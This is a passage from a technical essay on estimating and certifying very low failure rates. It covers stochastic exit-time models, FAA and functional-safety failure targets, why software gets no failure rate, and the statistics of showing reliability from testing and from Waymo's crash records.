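The landscape here is the parabola $V(x) = \theta x^2/2$, so $\Delta V = \theta a^2/2$ and the exponent $2\Delta V/\sigma^2$ equals $a^2/2s^2$. *Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations* (2021) gets the same exponent by minimizing the action directly, and finds that the starting position makes no difference to it. Grebenkov (2014), in *First Exit Times of Harmonically Trapped Particles*, derives an exact formula for the mean exit time. For large margins it becomes

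$$\text{MTTF} \approx \frac{1}{\theta}\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\frac{s}{a}\;e^{a^2/2s^2}.$$

With a margin of 4, the exponential is $e^8$, or 2,981, and the factor is 0.313 seconds. The MTTF is therefore about 934 seconds, or a little under 16 minutes. The exact formula gives nearly 17 minutes, so the approximation is already good. The table gives the MTTF for three margins, first as calculated and then for the case where the true wobble is 10% larger than the designer's estimate:

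| Estimated margin $a/s$ | Calculated MTTF | MTTF if $s$ is really 10% larger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.6 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 3.6 times |
| 6 | 3,800 hours | 180 hours | 21 times |
| 8 | 3.4 billion hours | 15 million hours | 235 times |

Doubling the margin from 4 to 8 raises the mean time to failure from about 16 minutes to about 390,000 years. If the model is right, a little extra margin therefore adds a lot of protection. Stronger steering helps less than a wider lane, because doubling $\theta$ only doubles the exponent, while doubling $a$ quadruples it. Doubling $\theta$ raises the mean time to failure from 16 minutes to about 270 hours.

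The last column shows the effect of an error in the model. For a fleet of ten thousand such vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year, the estimated MTTF in the bottom row implies less than one failure per century, while the true MTTF implies two per year. The estimates are least reliable for the designs that appear safest, because the effect of an error grows with the margin. A 1% increase in $s$ lowers the MTTF by about 14% at a margin of 4, but nearly halves it at a margin of 8.

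Estimating $s$ to within 10% takes about 50 independent measurements of the vehicle's position, and estimating it to within 1% takes about 5,000. If the noise is Gaussian, only about six in 100,000 measurements would lie beyond $4s$, and practically none beyond $8s$. The calculated MTTF assumes that the noise is still Gaussian at those distances, and 5,000 measurements are too few to check this.

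A steady push can shorten the MTTF as much as extra noise does. Suppose a crosswind shifts the vehicle's resting position a tenth of the way toward one edge. Grebenkov's formula for this case then gives an MTTF of about 17 million hours at a margin of 8, almost 200 times shorter than without the wind. If the wind moves the resting position to the edge, the MTTF no longer grows exponentially with the margin, and the vehicle leaves the lane after 2.7 seconds on average.

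Aleksian and Villeneuve prove that small errors in the drift and the noise change the exponent only slightly, but even a small change in the exponent can greatly reduce the MTTF. In the bottom row of the table, the 10% error lowers the exponent by about a sixth, from 32 to 26.4, and the MTTF falls by a factor of 235.

There would also be little warning before the vehicle left the lane. Its most likely path out is the reverse of its path back to the center, so the deviation grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every second. On this path, the vehicle is only 5% of the way to the edge three seconds before it leaves the lane, which at a margin of 8 is well within its normal wobble.

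### Walkers and heavy-tailed shocks

Byl and Tedrake's curves for simulated walkers have a similar shape. As the slope noise increased, the mean number of steps to a fall decreased "smoothly but precipitously", and their plot for the rimless wheel uses a logarithmic scale from a hundred to $10^{16}$ steps for noise between 1 and 3 degrees. This fits the exponential law but does not confirm it, because other steep curves would look much the same. The wheel also fails differently from the vehicle, usually through one bad step rather than a long climb toward the edge.

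*First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* (2007) finds that if the disturbances include heavy-tailed shocks, such as rare but very strong gusts of wind, most exits come from single large jumps. The exit time then grows much more slowly than exponentially as the noise weakens, and *The Kramers problem for SDEs driven by small, accelerated Lévy noise* (2019) describes cases in which it grows only as a power of one over the noise strength.

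## Failure-rate targets in aviation and functional safety

Whether a calculated failure rate is low enough depends on the application. A mean time to failure of 3,800 hours, like that of the lane-keeping vehicle with a margin of 6, would be excellent for a lawnmower but unacceptable for an airliner's flight controls. Regulators and standards bodies therefore set limits in advance, with stricter limits for failures that have worse consequences.

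The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new airliner designs and revised its requirements for their systems in August 2024. The requirements are in its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), but most of the numbers are in its advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular describes one acceptable way to show that a design complies, and manufacturers may propose another.

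### The aviation scale

The limits apply to failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the airplane or the people in and around it, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and it may have many possible causes. Engineers first judge how severe each failure condition would be, and the severity determines how rare it has to be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Limit per flight hour | Expected events in the example fleet, at the limit |
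|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ | 300,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or death or serious injury of a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | 30 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 |

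The last column is an illustration for a fleet of 5,000 airplanes of one type, each flying 60,000 hours. The fleet flies 300 million hours in total, so a failure condition exactly at the catastrophic limit would be expected to occur 0.3 times over the fleet's life.

The legal requirement uses the words in the third column. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody should anticipate the failure condition during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. The numerical limit fits this definition only loosely. In the example fleet, with 0.3 expected events, the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-0.3}$, or 26%. The FAA may also accept a calculated value up to three times the catastrophic limit, because data on component failures are rarely precise, and at that value the chance rises to 59%. For a type with only 200 airplanes, the limit gives 0.012 expected events. Relative to the definition,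 the same limit goes from strict to lenient as the fleet grows.

The unit is the average probability per flight hour, which is the chance of the failure condition on an average flight divided by the flight's length in hours. Averaging can hide short periods of high risk. MathPages, a website on mathematics and physics, compares two systems on an airplane whose flights last 10 hours on average. One has a constant failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The other has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour during the first 30 minutes and zero afterwards. Both have a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing on each flight, and so the same average, but during the first 30 minutes the second system's failure rate is twenty times the first's.

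The current circular closes this gap. If a failure condition matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA asks engineers to divide its probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. The uneven system then has a calculated probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the limit for catastrophic failure conditions. The FAA also asks for a better model than the average flight when the severity of a failure depends on flight length. For example, a slow fluid leak may be harmless on a flight of average length and critical on a longer one.

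### Where the figure of 10⁻⁹ came from

The FAA traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that airplane systems caused roughly 10% of them. They reasoned that system failures in a new design should cause severe accidents less than once in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

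This limit covered all catastrophic system failures together. To check it, a manufacturer had to analyze every one of them and add up the results, which the regulators came to see as onerous and somewhat impractical. They decided to assume that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a body of European regulators that worked together before the EU had its own aviation agency, gave the same derivation in an earlier circular, *System Design and Analysis*. The regulators say in the circular that they chose the number of a hundred conditions "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982.

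The figure is a risk budget, a total allowed failure probability divided into shares. (A controller can have a similar budget, with a share for each step of operation.) The shares guarantee the total only if there are no more failure conditions than assumed. If an airplane has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, their total rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times what the British regulators intended. Each condition would still comply, because the legal requirement applies to each one separately. Many conditions probably fall well below the limit, which lowers the total, but the limit does not ensure this.

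Flying has also become much safer since the 1960s, so the same calculation with today's accident rate would give a stricter figure. The FAA has kept the old values because service experience shows that airplane systems are still acceptably safe. It credits this to the combination of numbers, engineering judgment and designs that tolerate failures, so the good record is weak evidence that the numbers would be enough on their own.

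### What the number does not do

The FAA states that its failure-rate values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They apply to hazards that are "statistically controllable", roughly those whose rates engineers can estimate and manage. A calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure condition can happen. If a manufacturer calculates a rate of 10⁻¹¹ for an event that has already occurred twice in service, the calculation is almost certainly wrong.

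The most important restriction is that, under the FAA rule, no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophic failure condition. Engineers must assume that any one component or connection will fail during a flight, then show that the airplane survives. A bolt whose loss would bring the airplane down is therefore not exempt, even if its failure rate is 10⁻¹² per hour.

The FAA allows only narrow exceptions. Engineers do not have to consider a single failure in combination with weather or operating conditions that are extremely remote. They may also exclude failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree cannot happen, but they may not use probability calculations to argue this. The JAA likewise did not accept a clean service record as sufficient, saying it "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

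The ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe has a good statistical reason, although it seems severe for a scheme that otherwise accepts small probabilities. Nobody can observe one part for long enough to show that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, as the next section explains. Service records can support a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, and two independent parts with that rate can both fail together at a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The ban therefore forces manufacturers to derive very small probabilities from larger ones that they can check.

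The FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on crew errors, so safety analyses assign them no rate. If the crew can recognize a failure and the response does not overload them, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly. Suppose a system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the crew can always prevent disaster by pressing a switch. If crews miss the warning once in a hundred times, disasters happen at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the calculated figure does not include them. The FAA tries to limit this gap by having pilots and human-factors specialists review the warnings and required actions, with simulator or flight tests in difficult cases.

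The scheme also excludes some hazards. Separate design rules cover engine parts that break through the engine's casing. Emergency evacuation equipment has its own rules because the FAA found the possible scenarios too varied for anyone to determine their probability.

### Building a system's figure from its parts

Engineers usually calculate the probability of a failure condition with a fault tree. They put the condition at the top and work down through its causes to the failures of individual components. Causes are joined with "and" if they must occur together and with "or" if any one is enough. Engineers can then list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the condition.

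If the failures in a cut set are independent, the cut set's probability is the product of their probabilities. If all the cut sets are unlikely, the probability of the failure condition is close to the sum of their probabilities. A single component's probability of failure is close to its failure rate multiplied by the exposure time.

Suppose that an airplane has two hydraulic pumps, that either one is enough, and that each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. On a flight of 2.5 hours, each fails with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so both fail with probability 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. With a single pump the figure would be 10⁻⁵, so the spare pump improves it by a factor of 40,000. If $\lambda$ is the failure rate of each pump and $t$ the length of the flight, the general formula is

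$$\frac{(\lambda t)^2}{t} = \lambda^2 t,$$

so the risk per hour rises with the length of the flight. At 10 hours it is 10⁻⁹, right at the limit.

The calculation assumes that each pump has a constant failure rate, so the FAA asks for the rate in the flat part of the bathtub curve. If a component may wear out within the airplane's life, the manufacturer has to work out when to replace it. When a fault tree cannot easily represent how the system moves between working and failed states, engineers can use a Markov chain, like the one used to calculate the stumbling walker's failure rate.

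Some cut sets include events outside the airplane, and their probabilities can be very uncertain. The FAA publishes a list of values that manufacturers may use without further justification. It gives two values for the chance that a flight gets into a condition requiring a stall warning, which alerts the pilots before the wings lose lift. One, from in-service observation, is one flight in a hundred. The other, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, is four flights in a million. Suppose that a failed warning in such a condition would be catastrophic and that flights last an hour. The warning system's probability of failure per flight may then be at most 10⁻⁷ with the higher value and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ with the lower one, so the choice between two accepted values changes the requirement by a factor of 2,500.

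### Failures that nobody notices

The two hydraulic pumps start every flight in working order, because the crew or a mechanic would notice a broken one. A latent failure stays hidden until an inspection or a second failure reveals it. A backup valve, for example, may jam unnoticed because the airplane does not use it on normal flights. The valve's exposure time is the interval between inspections, which can be hundreds of times longer than a flight.

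The 2024 revision concentrates on latent failures. According to the FAA, gaps in the design standards for them had contributed to accidents and incidents, and the old rules allowed an airplane to have a hidden failure that could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, or otherwise limit how long they last. The requirement does not apply if the airplane would meet the limits for catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions even with the latent failure present.

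Stricter conditions apply if two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. Once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be "remote", which means about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with any one noticeable failure must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

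In the circular, the FAA works through an invented fault tree with flights of 2.5 hours. It has five pairs in which one failure is latent. In the table, A stands for an active failure, which shows itself when it happens, and L for a latent one:

| Pair | Active failure, per flight | Latent failure present | Both, per flight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and L1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Rejected, latent failure too likely |
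| A2 and L3 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Rejected, remaining risk too high |
| A4 and L3 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Rejected, remaining risk too high |
| A4 and L5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Accepted |
| A3 and L4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | Accepted |

The pair in the top row has a combined probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is below the catastrophic limit. But L1 fails at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, the chance that it has already failed is 4 in 1,000, four times the limit for an undetected failure. Checking it every 250 hours would reduce that chance to the limit of 1 in 1,000.

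L3 differs in that it is very unlikely to be in a failed state at any given time. But if it has failed, a failure of either A2 or A4 would be enough for a catastrophe, and their combined failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, three times the limit on the remaining risk. Checking L3 more often would not change this. The manufacturer would need to replace A2 and A4 with more reliable components or add a monitor that reveals the failure of L3 at once.

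The rules for such pairs do not apply to the example's other two combinations, a pair of active failures and a set of three failures. The probabilities of all seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. The design as a whole therefore meets the limit of 10⁻⁹, but the FAA would still reject it.

The average can be acceptable while a few airplanes carry nearly all the risk. Suppose the example fleet has this design, with all 5,000 airplanes in service and inspections spread evenly over time. At any moment, L1 would have failed on about ten of them, and neither the crew nor the passengers could tell. For these ten, the rate of catastrophe from A1 is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit, while the others have practically no risk from this pair.

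The FAA first proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for significant latent failures in general. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this could force costly redesigns of conventional systems. The FAA then moved the general limit into its guidance and kept it as law only for the pairs. European regulators had already adopted criteria for latent failures in January 2020.

### One cause, several failures

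Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and even a small departure from independence can make the result badly wrong. In the example of the two hydraulic pumps, if one pump failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fluid, these double failures happen at a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is 400 times the 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ that came from multiplying. A third pump of the same kind would barely help, because the contaminated fluid would disable it too.

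The FAA lists other likely common causes, including a local fire, a sensor that feeds several systems, a lost power supply and a maintenance mistake. To find these causes, engineers must examine each area of the airplane for equipment that could damage nearby parts, study outside events such as bird strikes and burst tires, and check the events that the fault tree treats as independent for shared errors in design, manufacture or maintenance.

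If the manufacturer cannot show that several failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure. The ban on catastrophic single failures then applies, however low the calculated probability. If contaminated fluid could disable both pumps, for example, the contamination would have to be impossible in practice, or the airplane would have to be able to survive the loss of both.

### Factories, cars and trains

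Outside aviation, the basic standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It is a standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system doing its job correctly, such as a shutdown system that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers assess how much a safety function has to reduce the risk of the plant, and this determines its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The 2010 edition sets these ranges for dangerous failures:

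| Level | Function needed at most once a year, failures per demand | Function needed more often or all the time, failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The column for rare demands exists because a shutdown system spends nearly all its time waiting, and its failures are latent. Suppose the valve jams at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and the plant tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Just before a test, the chance that it has jammed is about 0.9%. The average over the year is half of that, 0.44%, which is within SIL 2. If the pressure gets too high once every ten years, the valve will fail to stop it about once in 2,300 years. IEC 61508 uses the yearly average, whereas the FAA's example uses the probability of a latent failure just before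 the inspection, when it is highest.

IEC 61508 has a weaker version of the ban on single failures. A safety function that one hardware fault can disable cannot reach SIL 4, but it can reach the lower levels.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, a standard adapted from IEC 61508 for road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well drivers could control it. These ratings together give a level from A to D. Under the 2018 edition, the targets for random hardware failures are below 10⁻⁸ per hour for D and below 10⁻⁷ for C and B, with no target for A. The target therefore depends partly on how well drivers could control the hazard, whereas the FAA mostly assumes that a properly warned crew will act correctly.

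The strictest target for cars, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is ten times looser than the catastrophic limit for airliners, and there are far more cars. A million cars that each run 300 hours a year total 300 million hours every year, as many as the example fleet of airplanes flies in its whole life. At the target rate, they would have up to three dangerous hardware failures a year for each level D hazard, though not all of these would end in a crash.

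ISO 26262 allows faults that can cause the hazard alone and that no safety mechanism catches, but at level D they may make up at most 1% of the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware. Latent faults may make up at most 10% of the rest.

European railway standards, mainly EN 50126 and EN 50129, use the same four safety integrity levels (SILs) as IEC 61508, with the same ranges of failures per hour, such as 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4. EU law adds a limit similar to the one in aviation. Under Regulation 402/2013, as amended in 2015, the risk from a technical failure that could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths does not have to be reduced further if the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. For accidents that affect only a very small number of people but kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour.

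Similar figures apply to different things in different industries. The FAA's 10⁻⁹ applies to a failure condition of the whole airplane, while a SIL applies to one safety function, and a plant or a train can have many such functions. A manufacturer's figure of "10⁻⁹ per hour" means little unless the manufacturer also names the function or failure condition.

### Why software gets no failure rate

None of these calculations includes a rate for design mistakes. A pump fails because a part breaks, but a mistake in a program is there from the beginning. The FAA classes such mistakes as errors, which may cause failures but are not failures themselves. Its fault trees therefore use hardware failure rates, which do not measure whether the software is correct.

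The FAA instead expects manufacturers to follow a process it calls development assurance. They have to write down what each system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished design meets them. The worse the possible consequences of an error, the more rigorous the process has to be. The usual software standard, currently DO-178C, has 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for those whose errors could have only minor effects. One of the 71 is to show by testing that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the railway standards also tie the required software development methods to the safety level.

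The JAA explained the lack of a rate by saying that nobody can feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors left in software after testing. The FAA adds that exhaustive testing works only for simple systems. A program with a hundred on/off inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations, without counting the order in which the inputs arrive.

Redundancy is also much less effective against errors than against worn parts. Two computers running the same program will make the same mistake on the same input, so multiplying their failure probabilities would be meaningless. Separately written programs are better, but they can still share a mistake, particularly if both teams worked from the same faulty requirement. A made-up software failure rate in a fault tree could do harm by letting a manufacturer present an unknown probability as a very small one.

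Software can have a failure rate even though it is deterministic. The compass gait walker follows fixed laws of motion, and its failure rate comes entirely from the random ground. Similarly, a program with a hidden error fails when it receives an input that triggers the error, and under given conditions of use this happens at some rate. An annex to IEC 61508 accepts this reasoning for existing software and sets out how to argue for a failure rate from a record of use without failures.

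Without a failure rate for design errors, an engineer who calculates 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour for a failure condition has counted only hardware failures. If design errors cause the same condition once in ten million hours, its true rate is more than a hundred times higher, and the fault tree would not show this. The gap grows as manufacturers move more functions into software. Following DO-178 more rigorously should make errors rarer, but the standard gives no failure rate for any of its software levels and states that the levels should not be used as failure rates.

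The case for relying on the development process is strongest where the target is 10⁻⁹, because there is no practical way to measure so low a rate before the airplane enters service. Where the target is one failure in a thousand demands, as for many industrial shutdown systems, engineers can test the finished software directly, so relying on process alone is harder to justify.

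## What testing and service records can show about a failure rate

Suppose that a system with a constant failure rate $\lambda$ runs for $T$ hours without failing. The chance of such a clean record is $e^{-\lambda T}$. If $\lambda$ equals $3/T$, this is $e^{-3}$, or just under 5%, and for higher rates it is lower still. A system with a rate above $3/T$ would therefore produce a clean record of this length less than one time in twenty, so engineers conclude with 95% confidence that

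$$\lambda < \frac{3}{T}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for systems that operate on demand, where $n$ demands without a failure give an upper confidence bound of $3/n$ on the probability of failure per demand. If the record contains failures, the 3 becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

The table applies the rule to three failure rates:

| Rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
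|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A manufacturer can demonstrate the rate in the top row before selling anything. Even a large fleet in service can't demonstrate the rate in the bottom row, which is aviation's limit for catastrophic failure conditions. If the failure condition never occurred in the example fleet's 300 million hours, the record would show only that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

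The rule also assumes that the test hours resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

### Why nobody can test software to 10⁻⁹

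Software is the hardest case because engineers cannot calculate its failure rate from the known rates of its parts. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is very little data for estimating a rate.

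Testers usually fix the errors they find, and the improvement after each fix might help predict the final failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

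Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as errors are fixed, because the errors that cause frequent failures show up early. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In one large set of failure data, about a third of the errors each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new error, so a record from before the fix counts as evidence only if one trusts the fix.

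They also ask what a clean record is worth to someone with almost no prior knowledge of the system. One way to express this ignorance is to treat all failure rates as equally plausible at the start. After $t_0$ hours without failure, each rate $\lambda$ is then plausible in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of surviving another $t$ hours over all the rates gives

$$\int_0^\infty t_0\,e^{-\lambda t_0}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

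After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The chance of no failure is 95% only for the next 53 hours. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion already observed. This agrees with the rule of three, since the same calculation gives a 5% chance that the failure rate is above $3/t_0$, where $t_0$ is the number of failure-free hours observed.

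Prior knowledge could support a stronger claim than testing alone, but it would have to be very strong. In an example by Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system has even odds of running for a million hours without failure must practically believe this before the test begins. A good development process is one possible source of such a belief. If a process has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 92% after ten successes. For a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the argument is also circular, because nobody has been able to confirm that the ten earlier products met the target.

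Software may be safe even when testing cannot show it. Littlewood and Strigini note that years of service across many copies have shown some complex products to be extremely dependable, and they consider 10⁻⁹ a reasonable requirement for aircraft. But it is hard to know before a particular product enters service whether it meets that requirement. Butler and Finelli dislike the only two options they see, which are to relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach or to give up measuring.

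### Ways around the limit

Engineers have several ways to claim a lower failure rate than their test hours alone support, but each depends on an assumption they cannot confirm from those hours.

Accelerated testing runs a system faster than in real use, and it works best for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate the average time to the first failure for their 10-hour mission if each test takes a tenth of a second. It is 1.14 million years for a program that receives ten inputs a second in service, 32 years for one that receives an input every hour, and 16 months for one that receives an input every day. Flight controls receive inputs frequently, and programs that receive them rarely usually take much longer than a tenth of a second to run. Someone also has to check that each answer is right.

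Statistical testing is well suited to a shutdown system that acts once a year. Testers need 3,000 realistic demands without a failure to show that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software, although it also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

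Simulation is cheaper than testing but runs into the same arithmetic, since plain simulation needs about 100 failures to estimate a rate to within 10%. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common than they really are and then correcting for this. If the simulator makes a dangerous slope 10,000 times as common as in reality, each fall on such a slope counts as one ten-thousandth of a fall. In general, the estimated probability of failure from $N$ runs is

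$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failed runs}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the real probability of the disturbances in run $i$ and $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the simulator.

Importance sampling needs the real probabilities of very rare disturbances. A small error in the modeled noise greatly changed the lane-keeping vehicle's mean time to failure, and importance sampling would carry such an error into its estimate. The estimate also omits any hazard that the programmers left out of the simulator.

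Simulation is more convincing when it finds a high failure rate. In *TeraSim* (2025), researchers ran the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of everything around the car, so the figure leaves out perception errors.

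Near misses are far more common than accidents, and engineers can extrapolate from them. Suppose that a car comes within a second of a collision 100 times in a million miles, and within half a second 10 times. If the trend continues, it should collide about once in that distance. This extrapolation is reasonable if collisions are just the worst near misses. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that software often fails because of a particular, unobvious combination of events, with no stress building up beforehand. A car whose software mistakes one rare kind of object for open road may have no near misses before it hits one.

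### Independent versions of a program

Redundancy could offer the largest gain in reliability. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, whose outputs are put to a majority vote. The vote fails only if at least two versions are wrong. Each version fails on one input in a million. If failures are independent, the vote fails on about three inputs in a trillion, and at one input a second the system's failure rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as 1%.

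Testing cannot easily show whether two versions fail independently. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that both fail together once in ten million hours. If they failed independently, joint failures would be about a thousand times rarer. But even at the higher rate, a 100-year test would most likely include no joint failures.

When versions of a program fail together often enough to observe, they do so more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and failed together much more often than independent versions would have.

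Littlewood and Strigini explain why versions can fail together even if the teams never influence one another. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version is a sign that the input is hard. Suppose that all failures happen on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version fails 7% of the time. Each version then fails on 0.07% of all inputs, as in the experiment, but two versions fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that separate versions give some improvement over a single version, but nobody can say in advance how much.

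### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually have some reason to trust a new system, but not enough to say how plausible each possible failure rate is. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The engineer makes one statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$". Of all the sets of beliefs that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion.

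Suppose that the engineer wants to show that the rate is below a limit $p$, which is higher than $\varepsilon$, and that the statement carries confidence $\theta$. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly $\varepsilon$, with probability $\theta$, or just above $p$. Any higher rate would be easier to rule out with a clean record. After $T$ hours without failure, the probability that the rate is below $p$ is therefore at least

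$$\frac{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-pT}}.$$

If the limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and an engineer is initially 90% sure that the rate is at most 10⁻¹¹, the system has to run for about 755 million hours without failure before the engineer can be 95% sure that it meets the limit. That is about a quarter of the 3 billion hours the rule of three requires. An engineer who is initially 50% sure needs 2.97 billion hours, so that belief barely reduces the testing needed.

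Zhao and colleagues applied the approach to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The approach's main advantage over ordinary Bayesian inference is that the engineer has to defend only one belief. The evidence for that belief still has to come from the design or the development process.

### Self-driving cars and injuries

Road vehicles illustrate the limits of a service record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover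 the second.

Fleets have since become much larger. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on its safety website. It counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports and traffic estimates for the same areas and kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

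The counts in the table follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The last column is a separate calculation, which allows for chance in Waymo's counts but treats the human rate as exact:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
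| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

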